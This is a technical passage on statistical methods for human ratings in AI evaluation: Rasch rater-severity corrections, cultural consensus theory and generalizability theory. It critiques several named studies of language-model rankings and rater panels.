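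The opposite mistake, treating a difference in interpretation as a difference in strictness, is harder to detect. People who take "acceptable" to mean "nobody could object" will approve fewer jokes of every kind than people who take it to mean "most of the office would laugh". If the different reading lowers the log-odds of approval by the same amount for every joke, the first group only looks stricter, and no test for differential item functioning will detect the difference in meaning. Asking raters to explain a few of their answers might reveal it.

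### Correcting human labels in AI evaluation

Dawid and Skene's method corrects for some habits by estimating each rater's error rates. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for the items, including each item's difficulty. These methods infer a category for each item, while a Rasch model places each item on a continuous scale, which better suits ratings from "poor" to "excellent".

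In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the Rasch approach to data that OpenAI released in 2020. The data contain 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The 19 sources of the summaries included language models trained in different ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

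Three raters were fairly consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also tended to give scores in the middle of the scale. To capture that habit, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater separate category thresholds. When a rater's thresholds are far apart, a summary has to be much better or worse than average to get a score outside the middle.

The correction changed the order at the top. On raw averages, the model T5 led the trained systems, followed by a model trained on reference summaries of the same kind of news article, and then a model trained with human feedback. After the correction, two human-feedback models ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. T5 and the model trained on reference summaries came next. Some models with only basic pretraining stayed near the bottom in both rankings.

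Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the systems compare, because lenient raters raised some systems' scores and harsh or cautious raters lowered others'. They call the work a proof of concept, and there are good reasons to doubt the new ranking.

Rater severity can't explain all of the reordering, because a simpler model with no rater terms had already moved one human-feedback system above the model trained on reference summaries. Most raters seldom used low scores, and a Rasch-type scale stretches differences near the top that raw averages compress. This can change a ranking even if all raters are equally strict.

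The bigger problem is that the researchers fitted the model separately to each of the 19 sources, because they could not estimate a version with the source as an extra facet. A Rasch model determines only differences, so each fit needs its own zero point. A common choice is to set the average severity of the raters to zero. With chatbots X and Y, this would undo the correction. X's only rater would count as average, so X would score 0 and Y, the worse chatbot, would again come out ahead with 0.5. The paper describes no step that puts the 19 fits on a common scale, so it is unclear whether their quality estimates can be compared.

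The effect of a harsh rater also depends on which summaries they scored. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If so, a harsh rater would have lowered every system's scores and could hardly have favoured one system over another. But 6,312 ratings make fewer than ten per article, so many articles can't have had all 19 summaries rated. Counts of how often each rater scored each system would show how much rater severity needed correcting.

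A further check would be to shuffle the data many times and see how often a correction reverses a ranking by chance. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran such a test on a ranking of language models that grade essays, and none of the reversals after severity adjustment could be distinguished from chance. This doesn't refute the result for human raters, but it shows why a changed ranking needs a significance test.

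Assigning raters carefully can make it unnecessary to correct scores for rater severity. McManus and colleagues suggest pairing a strict examiner with a lenient one so that an exam can use the raw marks. An AI evaluation could have each rater score every system's reply to the same prompt. If every rater scores every item, a basic Rasch model with shared thresholds gives the same ranking as the raw totals.

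### When strictness is the opinion

If some raters object on principle to every joke about a colleague's body, the model counts their objections as severity. Correcting for severity can therefore look like removing a moral view in the name of fairness.

Whether it does so depends on what the corrected figure is for. Suppose six of ten raters have a severity of −2 and the other four, who object to such jokes, have a severity of 3, so the average is 0. If the joke about baldness has quality 1, a rater of average severity would approve it with probability 0.73, but none of the ten has that severity. The six approve with probability 0.95 and the four with probability 0.12, so the panel's expected approval rate is 62%.

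The 73% is reasonable for comparing this joke with one that different people rated. It is wrong as an estimate of how many people find the joke acceptable, because it replaces the four objectors and the six others with one hypothetical rater of moderate severity. To estimate public acceptance, a researcher can use the model to predict what raters of each severity would say, then average the predictions, weighting each severity by how common it is in the reference population (the people whose judgements the evaluation claims to represent). This removes the effect of who happened to rate which joke but still counts the objectors' view.

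*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) contains 50,070 online comments labelled by 11,143 people with overlapping assignments. Each comment's score is adjusted for rater strictness, but the dataset also treats strictness as part of a rater's perspective, and a model can use it to predict how a stricter or more lenient person would respond. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that raters who differ greatly in strictness should be expected to disagree, and that what matters is whether each reads the questions consistently. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) likewise interprets a rater's Rasch score as a tendency to see hate rather than an ability to detect it, because it assumes no correct answer.

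A single severity estimate per rater can still hide an opinion that applies only to certain items. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used the same hate speech data to estimate the severity of 4,276 raters twice, once for comments about Black people and once for comments about white people. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people rather than white people. For the median white rater, the figure was 0.97. An odds ratio of 1.42 would raise a 50% chance to about 59%, so the typical difference is modest. Raters varied widely within both groups, and most showed no statistically significant difference between their two estimates.

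When a rater's severity changes with the kind of item like this, researchers call it differential rater functioning. An ordinary severity correction treats the change as noise. A model with an extra term for the change can measure it, but setting that term to zero to produce a "fair" score would remove it again. Sachdeva and colleagues refuse to call these differences bias, because the word suggests a true answer that the raters missed. They would rather help the majority group become as sensitive as the minority group than average the two. They also reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy, so their position rests on a judgement about which sensitivities are warranted, and that judgement has to come from outside the model.

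Strictness can also reflect knowledge. Severity is measured relative to the panel, which can itself be too lenient. OpenAI's instructions for the news summaries capped factual accuracy at 5 out of 7 if a summary said anything not in the source. If most raters had overlooked this rule, someone who followed it would have looked severe, and correcting for severity would have raised that person's scores towards the mistaken majority's. Eckes notes that experienced raters may be harsher because they notice small flaws that others miss. Comparing raters' scores on a few items with scores set in advance from the written rules would show which raters are applying those rules.

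Where there is no such standard, a rater's pattern of strictness gives some clues. A rater who scores everything a point lower than other raters do probably just uses the scale differently. One who is lenient about spelling and strict only about jokes at a colleague's expense more likely holds a view about those jokes. A question with a concrete consequence, such as "Should the chatbot have refused to write this?", can also help. If two raters give a joke 3 and 5 out of 7 but both answer "no", they may only be using the numbers differently. If only one answers "yes", an evaluation of what people find acceptable should keep the difference.

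## Do raters share one view or hold several?

A severity correction places raters on a scale from lenient to strict. But a panel may contain two groups that confidently follow different rules. Tests for differential item functioning can find such groups only if researchers know, or can guess, whom to compare. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, needs only the ratings to check whether a single set of shared answers could have produced them.

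Romney, Weller and Batchelder designed the method for fieldwork in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). An anthropologist who asks townspeople which diseases are contagious will hear conflicting answers and won't know what the local belief is or who knows it best. A benchmark designer with ten ratings of a joke and no answer key is in much the same position.

### Knowing or guessing

The theory assumes that a person knows the group's shared answer to each yes-or-no question with probability $D$, which Romney and colleagues call the person's competence, and otherwise guesses. In the basic version, a guess is equally likely to be yes or no. Someone with a competence of 0.8 therefore gives the shared answer 90% of the time, because they know it 80% of the time and guess it in half of the remaining 20%.

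Two people with competences $D_1$ and $D_2$ both know the answer with probability $D_1D_2$, and then they match. In all other cases at least one of them is tossing a coin, so they match half the time:

$$P(\text{match}) = D_1D_2 + \frac{1-D_1D_2}{2} = \frac{1+D_1D_2}{2}$$

Competences of 0.8 and 0.5 give 70% agreement.

The formula can also be used to calculate competences from agreement rates, without an answer key. Doubling two people's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their competences, and three people provide three such products. If Ana and Ben match on 70% of items, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 60%, the products are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.20. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's competence, 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Ben's is then 0.5 and Cleo's 0.4. With more than three people, there are more equations than unknowns,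 and software finds the competences that fit best.

Each person's competence $D$ then determines how much their vote counts in reconstructing the key. The weight is $\ln\frac{1+D}{1-D}$, which is 2.20 for Ana, 1.10 for Ben and 0.85 for Cleo. If Ana answers "yes" and the other two answer "no", the odds are 9 to 7 that the shared answer is "yes". Dawid and Skene's method can overrule a majority in the same way.

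Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they inferred from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the reconstructed answer key was right on 39 questions. On the remaining question, most of the students wrongly believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus. With only four of the students, two good and two poor, the method still got 37 answers right, although the four had split evenly on ten of the questions.

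The formula can overstate competence when raters' guesses are not coin tosses. Two lenient raters who know nothing and guess "acceptable" 90% of the time would match on 82% of items ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and the formula would give each a competence of 0.8. Romney and colleagues recommend a second analysis using covariance, which measures how much more often two raters choose "acceptable" for the same items than their overall rates would predict. For these two raters, it would be about zero.

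### Testing for a single consensus

Cultural consensus theory, like Dawid and Skene's method, assumes each item has one answer, but it includes a way to check this. If everyone draws on the same answers, one number per person, their competence, explains the table of how much each pair of people agrees, apart from chance. Factor analysis looks for such a set of numbers, then for a second set that explains what the first leaves over. Each set's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it explains.

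Romney and colleagues require the first eigenvalue to be several times the second, and every person's loading on the first factor to be positive. For the 41 students, the eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of 5.1. The cut-off for this ratio is a convention. Researchers commonly treat a ratio above 3 as evidence of a single consensus, though *N of questions*, a guide to the method, recommends at least 4.

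Weller asked people in a Guatemalan town to classify 27 diseases. By this test, they seemed to share a view of which diseases were contagious but not of which needed hot or cold medicines, although many writers had treated the hot-cold distinction as a shared belief in Latin America. When 24 people sorted the diseases by whether they were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. When 23 people sorted them by whether they needed hot or cold medicines, these factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative competence values. The group did not split neatly into two camps either, because the 12 people with positive values also failed the test when Romney and colleagues analysed them separately.

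A set of questions can pass the test even when people are divided over particular ones. Fourteen of the 24 people called tonsillitis contagious and ten did not, yet the model gave the group's answer a probability above 99.99% for every disease, including this one. At a competence of 0.82, each extra vote multiplies the odds by about ten, so a lead of four votes gives odds of about 10,000 to 1. This figure assumes that there is a shared answer and that people are as likely to know it for tonsillitis as for measles. Romney and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any one question. A benchmark could likewise pass the test while its raters were split six to four over the joke about baldness.

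Two camps don't always lower the ratio, either. In each invented panel below, 100 people rate many jokes. Each person follows one of two rules about what is acceptable, with a competence of 0.8 in that rule. The ratios follow from the model if we ignore chance variation.

| Size of the camps | Jokes on which the rules agree | First eigenvalue divided by second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 1 | Fails |
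| 50 and 50 | 80% | 4 | Passes |
| 90 and 10 | 50% | 9 | Passes |
| 50 and 50 | 0% | No second factor | Passes on the ratio, but half the values are negative |

In the panel of 90 and 10, the ten dissenters have an estimated competence of zero, as if they had guessed about every joke. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, likewise warn that the eigenvalues may not reveal a camp that is small or whose answers resemble the majority's. In the panel with opposite rules, one set of numbers, positive for one camp and negative for the other, explains the whole table, so the signs matter as well as the ratio.

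### Models with several answer keys

Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008), in *When there is more than one answer key*, found two sets of shared beliefs in rural Bangladesh about the causes, signs and treatment of heavy bleeding after childbirth. One was associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with professionally trained ones. Combining both sets into a single answer key could produce a mixture that neither group believed.

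Anders and colleagues give each group its own answer key and assign each rater to one group. Their model for slider ratings has separate terms for how much a rater leans towards one end of the slider and how much of its length the rater uses. Anders and Batchelder had published a yes-or-no version in 2012. The researcher picks a number of groups, simulates ratings from the fitted model, and checks whether the eigenvalues of the simulated ratings resemble those of the real ones. In a trial with three simulated groups of 20 people rating 30 items, the model put everyone in the right group. The model had generated these data itself, so real raters would be harder to sort.

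*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) presents an extension that estimates the number of groups from the ratings. It also learns how each group's answers depend on an item's text or image, so it can predict ratings for unrated items. Gürkan and Suchow applied it to 40 datasets about jokes, faces, risks, leaders and food. A single consensus was not the best fit for any of them. The datasets averaged 4.82 groups, although in 23 of them one group contained at least half the raters.

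These counts probably overstate how many distinct views there are, because a group with only one member still counts. Allowing several groups also improved predictions only modestly, raising the average share of variance explained from 33% to 41%. For ratings of how funny jokes were, the model found 12 groups but explained 27% of the variance, the same as with one group. The finding that no dataset had a single consensus is therefore less useful than it sounds for deciding how many opinions an evaluation should keep separate.

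Groups may also differ more in tone than in content. In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), Gürkan and Suchow analysed a 2021 survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about the risks, benefits and regulation of AI. They found four groups, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. The smallest was consistently the most positive, and the group of 218 was consistently the most negative. These could be real differences in outlook, but people who simply favour the top of every scale would look similar. The analysis builds on a model by Anders and colleagues that sets the average lean towards either end of the scale to zero within each group, so any lean that a whole group shares is counted as its opinion.

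### Comparing models with a country's consensus

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used the theory to test whether language models reproduce both the answers that people in a country share and how strongly they share them. The study took its human answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and covered 146 questions in 12 domains and ten countries. It labeled five countries "single-culture" because they have little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five "multi-culture" because they have more (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). Ethnic diversity is at best a rough guide to shared opinion, since people of one ethnicity can be deeply divided.

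Ten models then answered as "someone from" each country would. Six wordings of the prompt produced 60 sets of answers per country, and Pothugunta and Lalor computed one consensus from these and another from the human answers. They compared the two in two ways:

- **Consensus consistency** is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer equals the human one. Each consensus answer is an average weighted by competence and rounded to the nearest option.
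- **Difference in variance** compares how tightly each side agrees internally. It is the share of variance explained by the first factor among the models, minus the same share among people. A positive number means that the models agree with each other more than people do.

| Domain | Countries | Consensus consistency | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Less diverse | 88% | +0.121 |
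| Corruption | More diverse | 80% | +0.228 |
| Well-being | Less diverse | 36% | −0.305 |
| Well-being | More diverse | 44% | −0.031 |
| Science and technology | Less diverse | 48% | +0.150 |
| Science and technology | More diverse | 36% | +0.202 |

On corruption, the models' answers usually matched the human answer but agreed with each other more than people's answers did, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On well-being in the less diverse countries, the models' answers mostly differed from the human answer and agreed with each other much less than people's did (a consensus gap). On science and technology, the models' answers agreed closely with each other but mostly differed from the human ones. Pothugunta and Lalor call this a heterogeneity gap because the models fail to reproduce the variety in people's answers.

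Pothugunta and Lalor list only five questions for each of these domains, which makes 25 comparisons per group of countries, so 88% means 22 matches. Corruption questions also have four options while science questions have ten, and an exact match is harder on a finer scale. Averages of 7.4 and 7.6 on the ten-point scale count as a mismatch, while 1.6 and 2.4 on the four-point scale count as a match. Some of the contrast between corruption and science may therefore come from the number of options.

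The well-being questions are an odd test of shared values because they cover experiences rather than norms. Respondents report how often in the past year their family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe at home. People in Germany or Japan may agree because few of them have gone hungry. A model that gets these answers wrong has made a real error, but about living conditions rather than culture.

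Comparing internal agreement is harder still, because the theory assumes that respondents answer independently once we allow for their shared answer key, and the 60 outputs don't come from 60 separate respondents. They come from ten models that each answered the questionnaire six times. Rewording a prompt may change a model's answer, but it doesn't create a new respondent. Pothugunta and Lalor also ran the models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their choice of words. Several of the models are also related, since five belong to the Qwen family and two are versions of Llama 3.

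Answers from a single source can easily be mistaken for a culture's shared view. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model played four people from each of 20 countries and judged 310 moral dilemmas. All 20 panels passed the single-consensus test, with a median eigenvalue ratio of about 23, far above the students' 5.1. The researchers took this as a sign that the four characters in each panel shared a coherent view, but a simpler explanation is that the same model produced all four sets of answers.

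Chance also inflates the share of variance that the first factor explains when there are few respondents and few questions. By a rough calculation, if everyone answered five questions at random, the first factor would still explain about 27% of the variance among a thousand people and about 43% among ten models that each repeated their random answers six times. The difference would be about +0.16 with no consensus in either group, and the figures for corruption and science lie between +0.12 and +0.23. Chance has less effect when respondents really agree, so it doesn't fully explain those figures, but zero is the wrong baseline for them. The −0.305 for well-being is more convincing because chance biases the difference upward.

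Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed each wording separately and found that the domain mattered more than the wording. Separate analysis removes the repetition but leaves only ten related models. A fairer comparison would give the human data the same structure, for example by drawing ten people at random, counting each six times, and repeating the draw to see how much the result varies. The ten models, among them GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Phi-3, are well behind current ones, so the results are weak evidence of how a new model would do.

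A study with matched groups offers better evidence that models can exaggerate agreement. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each person with a model that started from that person's initial answer. In two comparisons, the model groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. When Shao altered the puzzle so that models couldn't recall the answer, groups in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. However, the study measured agreement after discussion, and raters normally work alone.

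### What "competence" measures

In the know-or-guess model, competence is the probability of knowing an answer. Romney and colleagues had good reasons for calling it competence. Besides the general-knowledge test, they cite two university exams in which competence inferred from agreement correlated with marks at 0.98 and 0.89. They also cite Boster, who asked Aguaruna people to name manioc varieties growing in gardens. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, as one would expect if they knew the plants better.

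Small differences in competence scores may still be due to luck. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* draws on a demonstration by Weller that casts doubt on whether varying scores reflect real differences in knowledge. On the general-knowledge test, if all 41 students had been equally competent, guessing on 40 questions would have given their competence scores a standard deviation of about 0.14. The actual standard deviation, calculated from the answer key, was 0.19. A designer who dropped the lowest scorers from such a panel would lose some people who were just unlucky.

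Competence measures how well a person knows the group's beliefs, which can be false. In the Guatemalan data, 17 of 24 people classified polio as not contagious, so someone who correctly called it contagious would have received a lower competence score for that answer. According to *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, traditional birth attendants and lay women shared a consensus about bleeding after childbirth, with an eigenvalue ratio of 5.9 and an average competence of 0.59. The research aimed to identify beliefs that might delay women in seeking care. A high competence score in this study would have meant that someone knew the local beliefs well, including any dangerous ones.

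Familiarity with local customs is still a kind of knowledge, and an evaluation should measure it if it tests whether a chatbot understands those customs. For example, a visitor can be wrong about whether guests in a particular town should take off their shoes. Giving more weight to people who know the custom makes sense, as it did with the students.

On a contested moral question, by contrast, a rater who calls the joke about baldness unacceptable may know that most of her colleagues would laugh. The model can only treat her answer as an unlucky guess, and if she often disagrees with the majority, it will give her other ratings less weight too. Romney and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the questions concern shared beliefs, and say that personal preferences need other models.

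Pothugunta and Lalor make a similar point about their own scores. When they analysed models and people together, some models had higher competence than the average person in several domains. They take this to mean that those models were closer to the majority pattern, not that they had better cultural knowledge. A model that always gives the typical answer will score well, while a person's score drops with each answer that differs from it.

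Pothugunta and Lalor's formula also discards the sign of each person's value on the first factor. Everyone in a panel with two opposed camps could then look competent, and averaging the camps' answers might produce a "consensus" that nobody held. They don't report how many values were negative, so it is unclear whether this affected any of their results.

Asking raters both "Is this joke acceptable?" and "Would most people in your office find it acceptable?" would separate typicality from knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues asked for both kinds of answer in their study of common sense. Competence on the first question measures how typical a rater's own view is. Competence on the second measures how well the rater knows the office's norms, provided that the raters share an office. The woman who objects to the joke could score low on the first and high on the second.

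## How many raters does a reliable result need?

Suppose three people rate eight chatbots' answers to the same prompts and one chatbot scores highest. Three other people might have preferred a different one. Generalizability theory uses the ratings to estimate how well a ranking would hold with other raters and items. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced the theory in 1963. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) developed it for measurements with two sources of error, such as raters and items.

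### Where the variance comes from

In a crossed design, every rater judges every system's output on every item. The theory then splits the variance of the ratings, a measure of how spread out they are, into seven components:

$$\sigma^2_X=\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_r+\sigma^2_{ir}+\sigma^2_{si}+\sigma^2_{sr}+\sigma^2_{sir,e}$$

- $\sigma^2_s$ is the system variance, the real differences in quality that the evaluation is trying to detect.
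- $\sigma^2_i$, $\sigma^2_r$ and $\sigma^2_{ir}$ come from hard items, severe raters, and raters who are severe about particular items. In a crossed design they affect every system equally, so they don't change the ranking.
- $\sigma^2_{si}$ comes from systems that do better on some items than on others.
- $\sigma^2_{sr}$ comes from raters who favour particular systems, perhaps because they like long replies.
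- $\sigma^2_{sir,e}$ is everything left over, including careless clicks. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model carelessness separately, as noise that varies between sessions, but an evaluation can estimate that noise only if raters judge some items twice.

The generalizability coefficient compares the system variance with the errors that can change the ranking. For $n_r$ raters and $n_i$ items, it is

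$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{sr}}{n_r}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{sir,e}}{n_i n_r}}$$

It is roughly the correlation you would expect between the systems' average scores in two evaluations of the same size, each with new raters and items.

The system-by-rater term is divided only by $n_r$ because a rater who likes long replies likes them on every item. Adding items measures that person's taste more precisely, but only adding raters with other tastes can cancel it out.

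Suppose the system variance is 0.02 and the system-by-rater variance is 0.06. With unlimited items, the last two terms are zero. With three raters, the error is 0.06/3 = 0.02, so the coefficient can't exceed 0.02/0.04, or 0.5. With twelve raters, the error falls to 0.005 and the maximum rises to 0.8. The table also uses invented values of 0.1 for the system-by-item variance and 0.6 for the remainder.

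| Raters | Items | Ratings per system | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 25 | 300 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.80 |

Twelve raters with 25 items do better than three raters with 1,000 items, at a tenth of the cost.

Adding tasks can improve reliability more than adding raters. In *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, Brennan gives an example in which raters scored tasks performed by people, not AI systems. The person-by-task variance was 0.493, and the person-by-rater variance was zero to three decimals. Five tasks with three raters gave a coefficient of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater gave 0.82 with fewer ratings. If the aim had been to see who passed a fixed mark, task difficulty and rater severity would also have counted as error, and the coefficients would have been 0.70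 and 0.80.

### Eight systems, three raters

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, ran this kind of analysis on their own benchmark. Eight language models summed up the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated how well every model's emojis fitted 290 Bangla sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,960 ratings. Average scores ranged from 3.33 for Grok-4-Fast to 3.67 for Gemma-3-27B.

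Statisticians compare mean squares to decide whether such differences are real. A mean square measures the spread due to one source, scaled so that all the mean squares would be about equal if the ratings were only noise.

| Source | Mean square |
|---|---|
| Systems | 11.85 |
| System-by-rater interaction | 20.25 |
| Residual noise | 0.64 |

The mean square for systems is 18.6 times the residual mean square, a ratio that noise alone would produce less than once in $10^{16}$ tries. But it is only 0.59 times the mean square for the system-by-rater interaction (p = 0.76), so the raters disagreed about the systems more than the systems differed from each other.

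Comparisons between pairs of systems show the same contrast. Sadab and Sakhawat found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs when they tested across sentences, but in none when they treated each rater as one observation. All three raters preferred the same system in only five pairs, fewer than the roughly seven expected if each rater had chosen at random.

The winner also depends on which raters are on the panel. Removing one rater puts Claude-3-Haiku first, while removing another puts it last and Mistral-Large first. According to the paper's abstract, removing any of the three raters changes the winner, but in the paper's table, Gemma-3-27B stays first when the third rater is removed.

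Much of the disagreement was about the number of emojis. The systems averaged between 2.58 and 4.95 per sentence. One rater gave about 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third's ratings hardly changed. At 0.33 points per emoji, the first rater would score the system with the most emojis almost 0.8 points above the one with the fewest. That difference is more than twice the final gap between first and last place, and adding sentences would not cancel it out.

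### Three people or a sample of people?

Both significance tests are valid, but for different claims. The test against residual noise treats the raters as fixed, so it evaluates whether these three people would still see a difference between the systems on new sentences. To find out whether other Bangla speakers would see it too, we need the test against the interaction, which treats the raters as a sample.

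Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, stresses that the investigator decides which raters the result should extend to. A publisher whose three editors approve every text could treat them as fixed raters, since nobody else's taste matters. Benchmark designers usually want to say which system is better for people in general, so they have to treat their raters as a sample.

Whether raters are treated as fixed can change the coefficient greatly. If the three Bangla speakers are fixed, their tastes become part of what the evaluation measures, and the published figures imply a coefficient of about 0.92. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, finds a smaller increase, from 0.93 to 0.98, in simulated data where the raters are language models. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for claims about that particular panel, and asks researchers to state whether their own claim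 is limited in this way.

An analysis can treat raters as a sample even when they don't represent the wider population. Sadab and Sakhawat acknowledge that the three Bangla-speaking raters were all university-educated and of similar age. Even a large panel recruited in the same way would support conclusions only about people like them.

### Would 27 raters be enough?

Sadab and Sakhawat report a coefficient of 0.336 for their benchmark. They calculate that 27 raters would raise it to 0.8, a conventional threshold, and that 70 would raise it to 0.9. These figures require an estimate of the system variance, which the mean squares supply:

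$$\hat\sigma^2_s=\frac{MS_s-MS_{sr}-MS_{si}+MS_e}{n_i n_r}$$

Raters' tastes increase the mean square for systems as well as the one for the interaction, because an average over three people still reflects their tastes. Real differences between systems increase only the mean square for systems. The formula therefore subtracts the interaction mean square from the systems mean square, with a small adjustment for items. Here 11.85 minus 20.25 is already negative. The paper doesn't report $MS_{si}$, but a mean square can't be negative, so no value of it would make the result positive. Dividing by the 870 ratings per system gives an estimate of about −0.01.

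The published figures seem to come from using the variance of the eight average scores, 0.0119, as the system variance, which reproduces the 0.336, the 27 and the 70. But those averages differ partly because of the raters. The system-by-rater variance is about 0.068, so the tastes of three raters would be expected to produce a variance of about 0.023 between eight equally good systems, more than the 0.0119 observed. Counting all of the observed variance as real differences in quality treats rater noise as signal, and the formula then adds the same noise again as error.

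Negative variance estimates are a long-standing problem in this field because a true variance can't be negative. Shavelson and Webb (1981) listed them among the field's problems in *Generalizability Theory*, and NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025) warn that estimation methods that usually agree may give different results when an estimate is negative. The common remedy is to report zero, as *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) does. With a system variance of zero, the emoji benchmark's coefficient is 0 instead of 0.336, and no number of raters would make the ranking reliable because there would be no differences between the systems to measure.

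Zero is only the best estimate of the system variance, though. If the systems were equally good, a ratio of 0.59 or lower would occur about a quarter of the time, but moderate differences between systems could also have produced it. By a rough calculation, the 95% upper limit on the system variance is about a third of the system-by-rater variance, and at that limit 12 raters would be enough. The data are therefore compatible with needing 12 raters, with needing 27, or with no panel being large enough.

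Sadab and Sakhawat's broader warning still holds after the correction. Even with their own generous figure for system variance, the coefficient could not exceed about 0.35 with three raters, however many sentences they rated.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Most evaluations have a budget for a limited number of ratings, which can go toward rating more items or getting more raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a post on Google's research blog, Korn and Welty (2026) compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could each try the same 50 meals. They say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

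*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, is a simulation study. The team fitted statistical distributions to existing human ratings and used them to generate as many artificial ratings as they needed. They also simulated answers from two imaginary models: model A, which answered as the human population did, and model B, a distorted version of A. Since A was better by construction, the team could look for the smallest total number of ratings at which a significance test would detect the difference.

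The table gives that budget for two of the four metrics. Accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation is the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the raters' distribution. The numbers in brackets show how many raters per item gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
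| Toxicity (107,620 social media comments) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES (350 chatbot conversations, rated for safety) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code (4,554 items, rated for offensiveness in 21 countries) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| JobsQ1 (2,000 tweets about jobs, five categories) | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| JobsQ3 (the same tweets, 12 categories) | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

The advice to use more than ten raters suits results measured by total variation. For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets, and two of those four needed 2,500 ratings. The blog post says that accuracy benefits more from extra items, but its headline numbers are easy to quote without that qualification.

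The bracketed figures are also unsuitable for real evaluations because they cover too few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers about eight comments, and a budget of 250 with 240 raters per item covers a single tweet. So few items can work in a simulation that makes model B worse in much the same way on every item. Real models have strengths and weaknesses that vary across items, and eight comments would miss most of them.

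The best design also depends on whether a team wants to measure the size of a gap precisely or only to show that the gap exists. For total variation on the Toxicity data, 120 raters per item gave the lowest p-value, but five gave the narrowest confidence interval. Across the five datasets, the narrowest intervals came with between one and eight raters per item.

The budgets in the table assume a large gap between the models (a distortion of 0.3 in the team's units). *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), a related study by the same researchers, simulated ratings on a numerical scale with smaller distortions. A test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to find a significant difference between the two models' average errors. As a rule, halving a gap quadruples the data needed to detect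 it, so 1,000 ratings may not be enough to distinguish two leading models.

### Why accuracy and distance call for different designs

Measuring accuracy requires knowing only the most common answer to each item, and a single rater often gives that answer. Suppose model A gives the majority's answer on 80% of yes-or-no items and model B on 70%, and any one rater agrees with the majority 90% of the time. Scored against one rater per item, A gets 74% and B gets 66%, so A still leads, but by eight points instead of ten.

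Five raters per item would restore the gap to 9.8 points, an increase of less than a quarter. But the same budget would then cover only a fifth as many items, making the sampling error about 2.2 times as large, so one rater per item is the better choice here. The argument is weaker for items that divide raters, where a single rater contradicts the majority more often.

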